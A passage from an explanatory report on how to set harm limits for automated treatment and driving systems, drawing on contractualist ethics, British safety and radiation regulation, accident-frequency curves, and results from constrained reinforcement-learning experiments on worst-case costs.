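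How reliably the riskier rule does better in aggregate depends on how large its advantage is. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three, where caution looks even more reasonable in a single case. Over 100 independent repetitions, the riskier rule would save 102 people on average but do worse than the cautious one about 46% of the time. Even after 10,000 repetitions, it would do worse about 8% of the time. Designers therefore have to check with their own numbers whether a riskier rule is nearly certain to do better in aggregate.

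The argument for risk neutrality also depends on independence, which Thoma assumes. It fails for the designers when a fault is shared, such as the wrong entry in the dosing table. They therefore have good reason to be cautious about shared faults while being neutral about independent ones.

The people at the accidents may also see it differently from both the coordinator and the designer. Before the accidents, someone who will be one of the four victims doesn't know which one she will be. Her chance of rescue is 25% if the team always goes to the first accident and 37.5% if it always goes to the second, so she should want the designer's rule. Once the accidents have happened, the lone victim at the first has the strongest objection, because he will certainly die if the team goes elsewhere. The conflict between judging one decision and judging many is therefore partly the old disagreement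 about whether to ask people before or after they know their position.

Thoma's other example shows that caution can reflect only the decision-maker's attitude to risk. A self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% risk of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% risk of killing two people in another car. Thoma suggests that many drivers would stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would lead to 300 expected deaths instead of 200. On the ex ante view, changing lanes is right even in a single case, because it exposes nobody to a risk above 0.1%. The driver's aversion to a double death doesn't benefit the pedestrian, who faces a 0.3% risk because of it.

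### Matching the system to its users

The case for following a user's attitude to risk is stronger when only she bears the risk. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish two models. In the first, an agent is a proxy that represents its user and should copy her attitude to risk. In the second, it is an off-the-shelf tool designed to produce good results, and its developers set or restrict its attitude to risk, perhaps by offering a small menu of options. They cite experiments with money in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral, so a risk-neutral tool would suit few of its users.

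A treatment system seems closer to the tool. Patients expect it to know more than they do. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that doctors need not order every test a nervous patient asks for. But patients can reasonably disagree about whether a stronger effect is worth a higher risk. The system could offer a cautious plan and a bolder one, list the expected benefit and the risk of severe harm for each, and exclude any plan that exceeds a fixed cap.

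CVaR would be a clumsy way to represent a patient's caution. A patient who weighed harm by CVaR at α = 1% against a sure benefit would treat a 0.1% risk of death as a 10% risk and refuse many ordinary operations. An α nearer 50%, which at most doubles the risk, better represents a moderately cautious patient. The small α that suits a limit on rare harm across a population therefore does not show how any patient wants to be treated.

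If the system doesn't know a patient's attitude to risk, the philosopher Lara Buchak would have it assume the most risk-averse one within reason. She compares this to a carpool, where the driver needs everyone's permission to set off with broken seat belts but doesn't need permission to arrive late because she was fixing them. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this counts the harm of exposing people to a loss but neglects the harm of depriving them of a gain, and that treating the loss as more important is already risk-averse.

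The objection is especially strong in medicine, because the gain is often survival. A lower dose reduces the risk from the drug but raises the risk from the disease. If C counts only deaths that the drug causes, a cautious default could leave more patients dead. The designers should therefore include deaths from undertreatment in C before they apply Buchak's rule, so that the default is cautious in the sense patients expect.

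### Consent, and people who never chose

Ex ante contractualists ask whether a person had reason to accept a risk, but having a good reason to accept it does not replace her consent. A competent patient can refuse a drug that would be excellent for her. A limit therefore restricts what the service may offer, and each patient decides whether to accept what is offered.

She can meaningfully consent only if she has the figures in a form she can use and enough time to use them. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers publish the track record of each risk setting, as pension plans must for their investment options. They also warn against asking users to approve a plan at the last second just to shift legal liability. Their example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car alerted its human supervisor 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the supervisor was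 the only party to face criminal charges.

The pedestrian had not chosen any risk setting. Medical systems can also harm bystanders. A patient may willingly accept a painkiller that makes her drowsy, and then drive. Her consent and tolerance for risk don't justify the danger to a cyclist she passes, who gets none of the pain relief. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote Sven Ove Hansson's condition that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". The cyclist benefits from living in a society where people can get painkillers, and he may use them himself. That may justify exposing him to a small risk, but hardly to whatever risk the most risk-tolerant patient would accept.

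A service should therefore measure harm to non-users separately and set a limit on it that no user can adjust, so that the system cannot trade danger to cyclists against side effects in patients.

### Is a random assignment of risk fair?

When one of two people must be harmed, Thoma also finds it intuitively fairer to toss a coin than to simply pick the victim. The loser can still object after the toss, but the other person would have had an equally strong objection if harmed instead, so the decision passes Frick's decomposition test.

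A pooled limit on expected harm can produce a lottery in which a quarter of identical patients receive a riskier and more effective drug. This lottery is harder to defend. Because the patients are identical, the riskier drug is worth its risk either to all of them or to none. If it is worth the risk, the three quarters who didn't get it can ask why, and if it isn't, the quarter who did can ask why they were given it. Each patient's prospects steadily improve or steadily worsen as the share receiving the drug rises, so the best share for her is everyone or nobody, except in the rare case where the two drugs are exactly equal for her. The lottery exists only to meet a limit that the designers chose for the whole population.

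A lottery makes sense when something other than the patients' own interests, such as a shortage of the better drug, prevents equal treatment. If a service's policy leads it to draw lots when there is no shortage, this is a sign that the limit is in the wrong place, and the service should ask patients whether the risk is worth taking.

Rüger also warns against repeating the draw. Suppose two vaccines would each fail to protect a different, unknown group of 1,000 children, and the doctors pick one vaccine at random. If they then learn which children those are, they should not switch to the other vaccine, since that would only harm a different group. They should look for an option that is less bad for whoever loses, such as Vaccine 1.

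### What the service owes afterwards

The two views also differ on compensation. If Clara had good reason to take Vaccine 2 and has no complaint when it fails, the ex ante view seems to offer no grounds for paying her family. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* finds the ex ante view inadequate on what is owed to victims of risky but useful activities. An ex post contractualist has obvious grounds for compensation, because the victim's objection has its full strength and compensation reduces it.

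Here the ex post view seems more convincing, even for people who prefer the ex ante view when setting the limit. The 100 patients who die under Policy 2 were harmed by a practice that benefited the other 99,900. The service knew in advance that about 100 would die, so it can budget for them as it does for drugs. A patient left disabled needs income and care whether or not the risk was worth taking at the time.

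However, designers should not subtract compensation from the harm cost C. If they did, a system trained to stay within a limit could harm more people as long as somebody paid them, especially where payments were generous. Money also cannot compensate a patient who has died. The service can support her children, but it can only reduce her own objection by having kept the risk low and worth taking for her.

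## How established safety rules set the numbers

Moral arguments about imposing risk seldom produce a numerical limit, but regulators of factories, power stations and chemical plants have had to set limits anyway. Most of these limits protect each person separately. The regulators also require risk to be reduced below the limit wherever that is reasonable, so a designer who copies only the number will miss part of the rule.

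### Three regions of risk in Britain

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work in Great Britain. The standard statement of its approach is HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the prime minister, describes it as still the primary guidance for both HSE and the nuclear regulator. It sorts risks of death into three regions:

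- A yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose it, is unacceptable whatever the benefits, save in exceptional cases.
- A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and HSE will not usually press for more.
- A risk in between is tolerable only if those who create it have made it as low as reasonably practicable, a duty known as ALARP.

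The upper figures limit each person's probability of death in a single year, and therefore also their expected harm. A worker who spent 40 years at the limit would have a 3.9% chance of dying from the job.

Policy 2's risk of 0.1% over a year equals the limit for workers and is ten times the limit for the public. But the public limit suits the cyclist whom a drowsy patient endangers better than it suits the patient, who may accept a drug's risk to escape a larger risk from her illness.

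HSE traces the ALARP duty to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal weighed the risk from an unsecured mine road against the measures needed to remove it. Later judgments often required a measure unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. According to Fingleton, the nuclear sector takes this to mean that an operator at the upper level can refuse a measure only if it costs ten times its benefit, while at the lower level the factor is one.

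Suppose extra blood tests would prevent 0.01 expected deaths, and a service values preventing a death at £2 million, so the tests are worth £20,000. As the nuclear sector reads the rules, the service would have to spend up to £200,000 on the tests for patients near the upper risk limit, but only £20,000 for patients near the lower one. This works like a multiplier λ on harm that rises with the risk a person already faces, with a cap on top. The law behind it is unsettled. Fingleton wants to replace the gross disproportion test with a plain test of proportion, and cites a Supreme Court judge who called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute.

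HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 14,564 in mining and 1 in 21,438 in construction, so the construction rate was about a twentieth of the 1 in 1,000 limit for workers. Good practice and the duty to reduce risk presumably explain much of that gap. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, training pushes the policy up to the limit if reward rises with risk. A designer who adopted the 1 in 1,000 limit without the duty to reduce risk below it could end up with 21 times the death rate of construction. To imitate the British framework, designers need both a cap and a penalty for harm below the cap.

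Two details of the framework are worth copying. HSE usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who works exactly 40 hours a week. Otherwise an employer could meet the limit by regularly replacing workers so that nobody was exposed for long. A limit for a treatment service could likewise assume a patient who attends every visit. HSE is also stricter where prevention is cheap. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the limit for the general public, because refusing permission costs much less than altering what is already built.

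The framework also gives a real example of how pooled figures can mislead. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from gas, averaged over the whole population, was 1 in 1,510,000, which is within the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took enforcement action because landlords who skipped safety checks were putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. As in Policy 4, the average risk was low even though an identifiable minority faced a much higher one.

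### Dose limits and collective dose

Radiation protection follows three principles from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). A use of radiation must do more good than harm, doses must be as low as reasonably achievable, and no individual's dose may exceed a limit. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* warns that the limits alone do not protect people adequately.

UK law limits radiation doses to 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year for workers and 1 mSv for members of the public. Regulators convert doses into risks with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every extra mSv adds 0.005% to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer, however small the dose. Fingleton gives the doses below, and multiplying each dose in mSv by 0.005% gives the risk.

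| Dose in a year | Where it comes from | Added risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mSv | legal limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2.7 mSv | average exposure in the UK, mostly natural and medical | 1 in 7,400 |
| 1 mSv | legal limit for the public | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.3 mSv | most that planners should allow the public from one source | 1 in 67,000 |
| 0.08 mSv | one transatlantic flight | 1 in 250,000 |
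| 0.02 mSv | the nuclear regulator's objective for people off the site | 1 in a million |

The workers' limit matches HSE's 1 in 1,000, though a death from radiation may come decades after exposure. Since risk is proportional to dose in the model, a dose limit is a per-person limit on expected harm. Instruments can measure doses, whereas nobody could confirm a risk of 1 in 20,000 by counting cancers around one power station. Few limits on automated decisions have this practical advantage, but where a drug's danger depends on a known exposure, such as its level in the blood, designers could limit that exposure in the same way.

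Collective dose is the sum of everyone's doses. ICRPaedia recommends it as a tool for the second principle, keeping doses low, but it can conflict with protecting individuals. Suppose four experts can finish a repair with 15 mSv each, while 20 novices, who are slower, would receive 5 mSv each. Both plans are within the legal limit. The experts' collective dose is 60 mSv and the novices' is 100 mSv, which under the model means 0.003 and 0.005 expected deaths. Minimising collective dose would mean choosing the experts, but if the employer had set a planning ceiling of 10 mSv per person, only the novices could do the job.

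The choice between a pooled and a per-person limit arises here too. The radiation rules set a hard limit on each person's dose, then use collective dose to help choose among the remaining options. One reason for caution about the collective total is that the model is uncertain at very low doses. Fingleton notes that ICRP itself advises against predicting a number of deaths by adding up tiny doses over many people.

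### Curves for accidents that kill many people

Neither HSE's individual limits nor a dose limit would notice that everyone might die together. For that, regulators plot F(N), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N, and require the curve to stay below a line such as

F(N) ≤ k / Nᵃ.

This amounts to a chance constraint on total deaths at every level of N. HSE fixes one point by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency at a single major industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. With a slope of a = 1, N × F(N) is the same at every N. Some countries have used steeper lines, including the Netherlands with a = 2. These give large accidents extra weight, which builds in catastrophe aversion, a disputed principle. The table gives the limits for both slopes, using lines that pass through HSE's point.

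| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, a = 1 | Highest yearly frequency, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20 billion |

Policy 5 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 100,000 patients, so it fails at every level from 50 deaths upwards. To pass with a = 1, the service would have to cut the chance of a wrong entry in the dosing table to 1 in 10 million a year. With a = 2, the chance would have to be 1 in 20 billion a year, and it is hard to believe that any table people maintain could be that reliable.

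Policy 2 passes if the curve counts deaths per accident, because each of its roughly 100 deaths is a separate event. It would fail if the designers applied the same curve to total deaths in a year, since a year with at least 50 deaths is practically certain. The designers therefore have to define an event, for instance as all deaths involving the same faulty table or software release. They also have to say how many services may each use the whole allowance, because a thousand sites at HSE's limit would produce an accident with at least 50 deaths about every five years.

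Britain also limits how many people a nuclear accident could reach. Stephenson Harwood's *Too Close To Home* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail test of the population within 30 kilometres of a proposed reactor. The test weights people by their distance and caps the weighted density at the equivalent of 5,000 per square kilometre in any 30-degree slice around the site, and 1,000 within any radius. It does not depend on an estimate of how likely an accident is. A health service could similarly cap the number of patients who depend on one dosing table until the table has a record of safe use, which seems more credible than claiming a risk of 1 in 20 billion.

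### A planner for automated cars

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine several kinds of limit in one program. The planner repeatedly generates possible paths for the car. For each path and each road user i, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm H, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the highest value along the path as that person's risk Rᵢ. The harm comes from

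H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)),

where Δv is the change in speed that the crash would cause, c_area depends on the point of impact, and the coefficients come from American crash records. Age and sex play no part.

The planner rejects every path on which a risk exceeds a maximum, R_max, unless no acceptable path exists. Among the acceptable paths it picks the one with the lowest total cost for risk, comfort and travel time. If none is acceptable, only risk counts. The cost of risk is

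J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R,

where the w's are weights and the terms are:

- J_B, the average risk over all n road users;
- J_E, the average difference in risk between two road users;
- J_M = (the largest H)^g with g ≥ 1, which looks at the worst possible harm and ignores its probability;
- J_R = Σ rᵢRᵢ, a discount for people who are themselves responsible for the danger, with rᵢ between 0 and 1.

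(The printed formula repeats J_B in the last place, but the text describes J_R.)

The equality term can lead the planner to increase risk without benefiting anyone. Suppose three road users face risks of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.004. The average risk is 0.003 and the average difference is 0.002, so with equal weights the two terms add up to 0.005. If all three faced a risk of 0.0045, the average difference would be zero and the sum would be only 0.0045. Other things being equal, the planner would choose this second path, although it is riskier for all three. Setting a maximum risk or giving priority to the person at highest risk does not have this effect.

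The discount for responsibility is flawed as printed. J_B is an average but J_R is a sum, so together they give a person's risk the weight w_B(1/n − rᵢ). With four road users, that weight is negative for anyone whose rᵢ is above a quarter, so these two terms would reward the car for endangering that person. Geisslinger and colleagues say their choice of weights prevents this, but that is true only if J_R is also an average.

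Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner, with equal weights, through 2,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with a selfish planner that minimises only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, those to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower than under the selfish planner, while the car's own risk was similar. But in the simulated accidents, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same harm under both planners, which the researchers put down partly to the small number of accidents. The planner therefore changes calculated risks as intended, but the evidence that it prevents injuries to the most vulnerable is weak. The test also left out responsibility, because the simulated road users could not react to the car.

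The paper leaves R_max and the weights for society to decide. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) adds another choice, because its planner can minimise risk from the viewpoint of any road user. The rules for automated vehicles are less specific than either planner. A 2020 United Nations framework, which Geisslinger and colleagues quote, says that such a vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Neither phrase specifies how much risk one overtaking manoeuvre may carry. If the comparison with human drivers uses only total casualties, it is also a pooled standard, and a fleet could meet it while shifting risk from passengers to cyclists.

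### From a yearly cap to a single decision

Yearly limits are of little direct use to a system that decides something several times a week. Suppose a service adopts the public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and its system makes 200 decisions a year about each person. Equal shares give

0.0001 / 200 = 0.0000005,

or 5 in 10 million per decision. If a death counts as 100, that is an expected harm of 0.00005.

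This division is safe even if the risks are related. For independent risks the exact figure is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(1/200), or 5.00025 in 10 million, so the simple method gives away almost nothing. It does depend on four assumptions:

- Nobody receives more than 200 decisions a year. If 200 is only the average, a person with 600 could face a yearly risk of 3 in 10,000.
- Each decision's risk holds for the person concerned, given what the system knows about her. An average over all patients would let Policy 4 back in.
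- The risk includes deaths that come after the year has ended, and deaths from treatment wrongly withheld.
- The system may use the whole cap. If it gets 30%, the share of the public dose limit that one radiation source may use, the figure falls to 1.5 in 10 million.

A 5 in 10 million risk of death per decision corresponds to a radiation dose of 0.01 mSv, an eighth of the dose from a transatlantic flight. For 100,000 people, the system would make 20 million decisions a year and cause at most 10 expected deaths. The cap would still allow a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared error kills everybody in a given year, which is a thousand times what the gentler accident curve permits. A service with a shared dosing table therefore needs both the cap and the accident curve.

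### Are the numbers arbitrary?

Many of these thresholds match risks that people already tolerated. Risktec, a consultancy, says that HSE chose 1 in 1,000 for workers because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already ran. The criterion for 50 deaths, 1 in 5,000, comes from a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those plants just tolerable after improvements. That history does not show that 1 in 5,000 is right for a chemical works elsewhere, let alone for a prescribing system.

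HSE accepts much of this. It calls its figures guidelines to be used with common sense, says that tolerability changes with time and place, and doubts that the accident criterion suits burst dams or crowded stadiums. It had also said that other industries need not adopt precisely the original nuclear limits. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, reports that industry still uses the figures widely.

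The better defence is that a fixed number constrains people who would like a different one. Stephenson Harwood, which does not favour the population test, concedes that it lets developers know where they stand. The same defence applies to an automated service, because designers who pick the cap after seeing which policy earns the most reward can always find a number that allows that policy. Publishing a round figure beforehand can still rule out some policies, even though the figure is arbitrary within a factor of two or three.

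Fingleton complains that low thresholds turn into targets. The 0.02 mSv objective is less than a hundredth of the radiation dose the average person in the UK receives anyway. Its defenders reply that inspectors use it only to decide when to stop asking questions. He answers that operators spend money to meet the objectives because the regulator describes them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations". The regulator lowered some of the objectives in 2006 because average doses had fallen, although its estimates of the danger had hardly changed.

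He adds that if these costs prevent or delay nuclear plants, the country burns more gas, which also damages health. Regulators cannot count that harm in individual decisions, and he thinks the government should count it when it defines what is tolerable.

These figures may soon change. In March 2026 ministers told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would review how the nuclear sector interprets the framework. The nuclear regulator is also revising the principles that contain its numerical targets and expects to publish the revised version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

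### Risks a person already bears

A limit on each activity does not limit a person's total risk from several activities. Someone who lives near five plants, each at the public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, faces a total risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year.

HSE compares its lower threshold, a 1 in a million risk of death a year, with the background risk of death, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. The threshold is far smaller, and activities such as supplying electricity also save lives. This is a fair defence of the lower threshold, but it does not address the combined risk to someone who lives near five plants.

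In radiation protection, ICRP (2007) limits a person's total dose from all regulated sources to 1 mSv a year and sets a lower constraint for each source, so three sources at 0.3 mSv each still leave a person under the limit. The limit excludes natural radiation, so people in Cornwall, who receive 8.3 mSv a year on average, largely because of radon, may receive the same extra 1 mSv as anyone else. This is defensible under the linear model, because the extra dose adds the same risk wherever a person lives.

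Drug risks often do not simply add up as radiation doses do. A painkiller that is safe for most people can be dangerous to someone who has failing kidneys or takes a blood thinner. A service that adopts the radiation scheme should therefore divide one yearly cap among all the systems that make decisions about a patient, and each system should calculate the risk it adds given the patient's illnesses and other drugs.

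## Training a system to the limit and what tests have found

When designers know every transition probability and can list the states, they can use a linear program to find the best policy under a limit on expected harm. Most treatment systems are too complicated for this method and have to learn from simulated or recorded experience, so designers apply the limit during training as a penalty on harm. Only tests can then show whether the finished policy stays within the limit, and much of the testing so far has used simulated robots and language models.

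### Training with a multiplier on mean cost

The usual method takes the expression J(π) − λ(E[C] − d) and adjusts the policy and the multiplier λ in turn. It works in episodes, where an episode is one complete course, such as a patient's year of visits. Each round has five steps:

1. The system follows its current policy for a batch of episodes and records every state, action, reward and cost.
2. Two neural networks, called critics, learn to predict future reward and future cost. The cost critic's target at each step is the cost that followed plus its own prediction for the next state. Over many rounds, a harm late in an episode raises the predicted cost of the decisions that led to it.
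3. For each recorded action, the program estimates how much more reward and how much more cost it brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. These are the advantages A_r and A_c.
4. The program changes the policy so that actions with a high A_r − λA_c become slightly more likely.
5. It moves the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(mean cost − d)), where η is a small step size.

With d = 25 and η = 0.01, a batch with a mean cost of 55 raises λ by 0.3. This step depends only on the batch's mean cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy whose cost per episode is 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is below d, so training lowers λ, even though a tenth of the episodes have a cost four times the budget.

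The multiplier λ can also overshoot, because it keeps rising until the policy has already become safe. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) uses a controller that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its latest change. The controller stops accumulating error while λ is at its highest or lowest permitted value. Without this pause, the average worst-case cost rose in all three tasks tested, though results varied too much between runs to be sure of the effect.

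Tetteh and Fleming got worse results with a simulated four-legged robot. In a single run with a multiplier that reacted to recent costs, the return (total reward) fell from 2,715 during training to −628 at the end. They then set a fixed λ by hand for each task. This is steadier, but a fixed λ isn't tied to the limit d, so someone has to test the finished policy to learn whether it meets the limit.

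### Charging only for courses that exceed the limit

The multiplier above charges for every unit of cost, including costs in courses that stay well within the limit. Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, add the running total of harm to the state and charge only when a course's total C passes a level x. The size of the charge determines which limit the training enforces:

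- A charge of λC, the whole total, can enforce a limit of x on expected harm.
- A flat charge of λ corresponds to a chance constraint.
- A charge of λ(C − x) corresponds to a limit on the expected excess over x.

Jiang and colleagues present the last as a form of CVaR limit. This is correct only if x is the right value of ν in the CVaR formula, so designers would have to train at several levels and compare the results.

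For the first kind of charge, the paper proves that a large enough λ always produces a policy that meets the limit on expected harm. In its example, two routes each have a reward of 8 and a harm of 5, a third has a reward of 3 and a harm of 3, and the limit on mean harm is 4. With an ordinary multiplier, the third route becomes preferable once λ exceeds 2.5. If only routes over the limit incur the charge, λ only has to exceed 1.

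In this example, though, the guarantee lowers the reward. The best policy under a mean limit of 4 takes a more harmful route half the time, for an average reward of 5.5. With λ above 1, the new method always prefers the less harmful route, for a reward of 3, unless the designers force it to make some random choices. It thus turns a limit on average harm into a limit on the harm in each course. Designers who worry about the few people who suffer the most harm may prefer that, but they would be solving a different problem from the one they wrote down.

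### A critic that learns the whole distribution

An ordinary cost critic predicts one number for each state and action, the expected future cost. A distributional critic predicts several quantiles, the levels that the cost stays below with given probabilities. To learn the 90% quantile, it minimises an error that weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, which is smallest when a tenth of the outcomes lie above the prediction. The training penalty can then be λ times the average of the top few quantiles instead of the mean.

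Tetteh and Fleming built a system of this kind, OQ-SAC, whose cost critics each predict 16 quantiles. Its penalty averages the highest four, which represent the worst quarter of outcomes. Suppose one action always has a cost of 8, and another has a cost of 128 one time in 16 and zero otherwise. Both have a mean cost of 8, but the top four quantiles average 8 for the first and 32 for the second, so training penalises the second four times as heavily.

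For rarer harm, this method can be worse than an ordinary critic. Its 16 quantiles are evenly spaced, with the highest at 96.9%. Under Policy 2, 0.1% of patients die and nothing in their records distinguishes them, so the true value of all 16 quantiles is zero. A well-trained quantile critic would therefore predict almost no harm, while an ordinary critic would predict the mean of 0.1. The critic would need more than 500 evenly spaced quantiles for the highest one to reflect the deaths.

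Another method, WCSAC, learns the mean and variance of future cost and assumes that cost follows a bell curve. For Policy 2, this overstates the CVaR at α = 10% (about 5.7, when the true figure is 1) and badly understates it at α = 0.1% (about 10.7, when the true figure is 100). The deaths are in that worst 0.1% of outcomes.

All these critics need examples of harm, but a fairly safe policy rarely produces them. Tetteh and Fleming draw a quarter of each training sample from the most harmful 10% of stored steps. This gives the critics more examples to learn from, but it also makes harm look more common than it is unless the oversampling is corrected for.

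### Five standard algorithms and their worst episodes

Tetteh and Fleming's main test, from October 2026, measures how standard methods treat the tail. It uses Safety-Gymnasium, a public set of simulated robot tasks. In the navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The number of kinds of violation under way is counted at each of up to 1,000 steps, and the limit for an episode's total is 25. Tetteh and Fleming trained five algorithms designed to keep the mean total within that limit. They then ran each finished policy for 100 episodes with new layouts and averaged the ten highest totals.

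| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of worst tenth | Worst tenth as multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
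| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

The worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. However, eight of the nine rows also exceed the mean limit, so the table mainly shows algorithms failing to meet the limit they were designed to meet. Only CPO on PointGoal1 kept its mean within the limit of 25, and it had almost stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the others. The table is therefore weak evidence that a useful policy can meet a mean limit and still have a very bad tail.

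Hou and colleagues tested for that pattern more directly on other tasks and costs. They found it in 18 of their 175 trained policies, which met the mean budget but exceeded it in the worst of 20 test episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming also hold the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to the same limit of 25 as the mean, which is very strict. Since costs are never negative, a mean of 25 allows the worst tenth to average as much as 250, ten times the mean. In a further test, on a task called PointPush1, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20, and its worst tenth averaged 204. The ratio cannot exceed ten, so the small excess must come from rounding, and practically the whole cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes.

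### Tighter constraints on crowded tasks

Could a stricter method have controlled the tail? Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of constraints on PointGoal1, and two of the families again on PointButton1:

- Feasibility gating. A critic predicts whether a violation lies ahead. The system pursues reward in states that look safe and only reduces danger in the others.
- Budget as state. The state includes the unspent share of the budget, and once the budget has run out, a penalty replaces the reward.
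- Tail-driven multiplier. λ responds to the tail of the ten most recent training episodes, measured by their worst tenth or by their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so this is a very noisy signal.
- Quantile critic. The penalty uses the top share of 32 predicted quantiles.

No policy brought the worst tenth within the budget. As the penalty grew, the return fell towards zero, while the worst tenth stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the worst tenth stayed between 200 and 420. The study included 38 training runs, each with a single random seed, and measured 17 policies on PointGoal1 in the standard test, including one trained without any constraint.

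Two things might explain why a heavier penalty on cost could make the worst episodes costlier. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, which makes it hard to penalise entering them without also discouraging the task, but they did not isolate the cause. A robot that has stopped pursuing its task may also stay in a hazard and add to its cost at every step. One of their results fits this second explanation. With two hazards on PointGoal1, OQ-SAC had a return of −0.4 and stayed within the budget in 94% of episodes, yet its worst tenth had an average cost of 116.

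A treatment system could fail in a similar way by learning to do nothing, unless C includes harm from undertreatment.

### Where the tail came under control

The results were much better for robots that learn to run under a speed limit. In these locomotion tasks, each time step above the speed limit counts as one violation, and the allowed total is again 25 per episode.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return, worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian: return, worst tenth | PPO-Lagrangian: return, worst tenth |
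|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868, 0 | 3,255, 597 | 3,146, 581 |
| Hopper | 877, 1.0 | 1,164, 97 | 517, 18 |
| Ant | 2,656, 0.9 | 2,909, 6.1 | 171, 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617, 10.7 | 1,273, 6.8 | 551, 54 |

OQ-SAC kept the worst tenth within 25 in every run on the first three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The standard methods had their worst tails on HalfCheetah and Hopper, but the tail penalty does not seem to explain OQ-SAC's success there. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on the mean of all 16 quantiles, the system was still safe in every run on both tasks, and its return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246.

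Ordinary training with a stricter mean budget also sometimes controlled the tail. SAC-Lagrangian did so on HalfCheetah with a training budget of 10 instead of 25, and on Hopper with a budget of 5, though each result comes from one run. PPO-Lagrangian succeeded on Hopper with a budget of 5 but never on HalfCheetah. A designer could try a stricter budget first, since it needs no new algorithm.

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to how often an episode is both safe and successful. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in all 200 recorded episodes on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, with high returns on both. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes earned almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes did well, but only 7% of episodes were safe. The worst tenth can average 25 or less only if more than 90% of episodes stay within the budget.

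The explanation comes close to restating the result. If nearly all of a policy's episodes are safe and successful, its tail is usually under control already, so the observation describes a trained policy more than it predicts which tasks will be manageable. Methods succeeded only on running tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Varying the difficulty within PointGoal1 did little to settle the question. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 and then 177, but each figure comes from a single run, and even the version with one hazard exceeded the budget.

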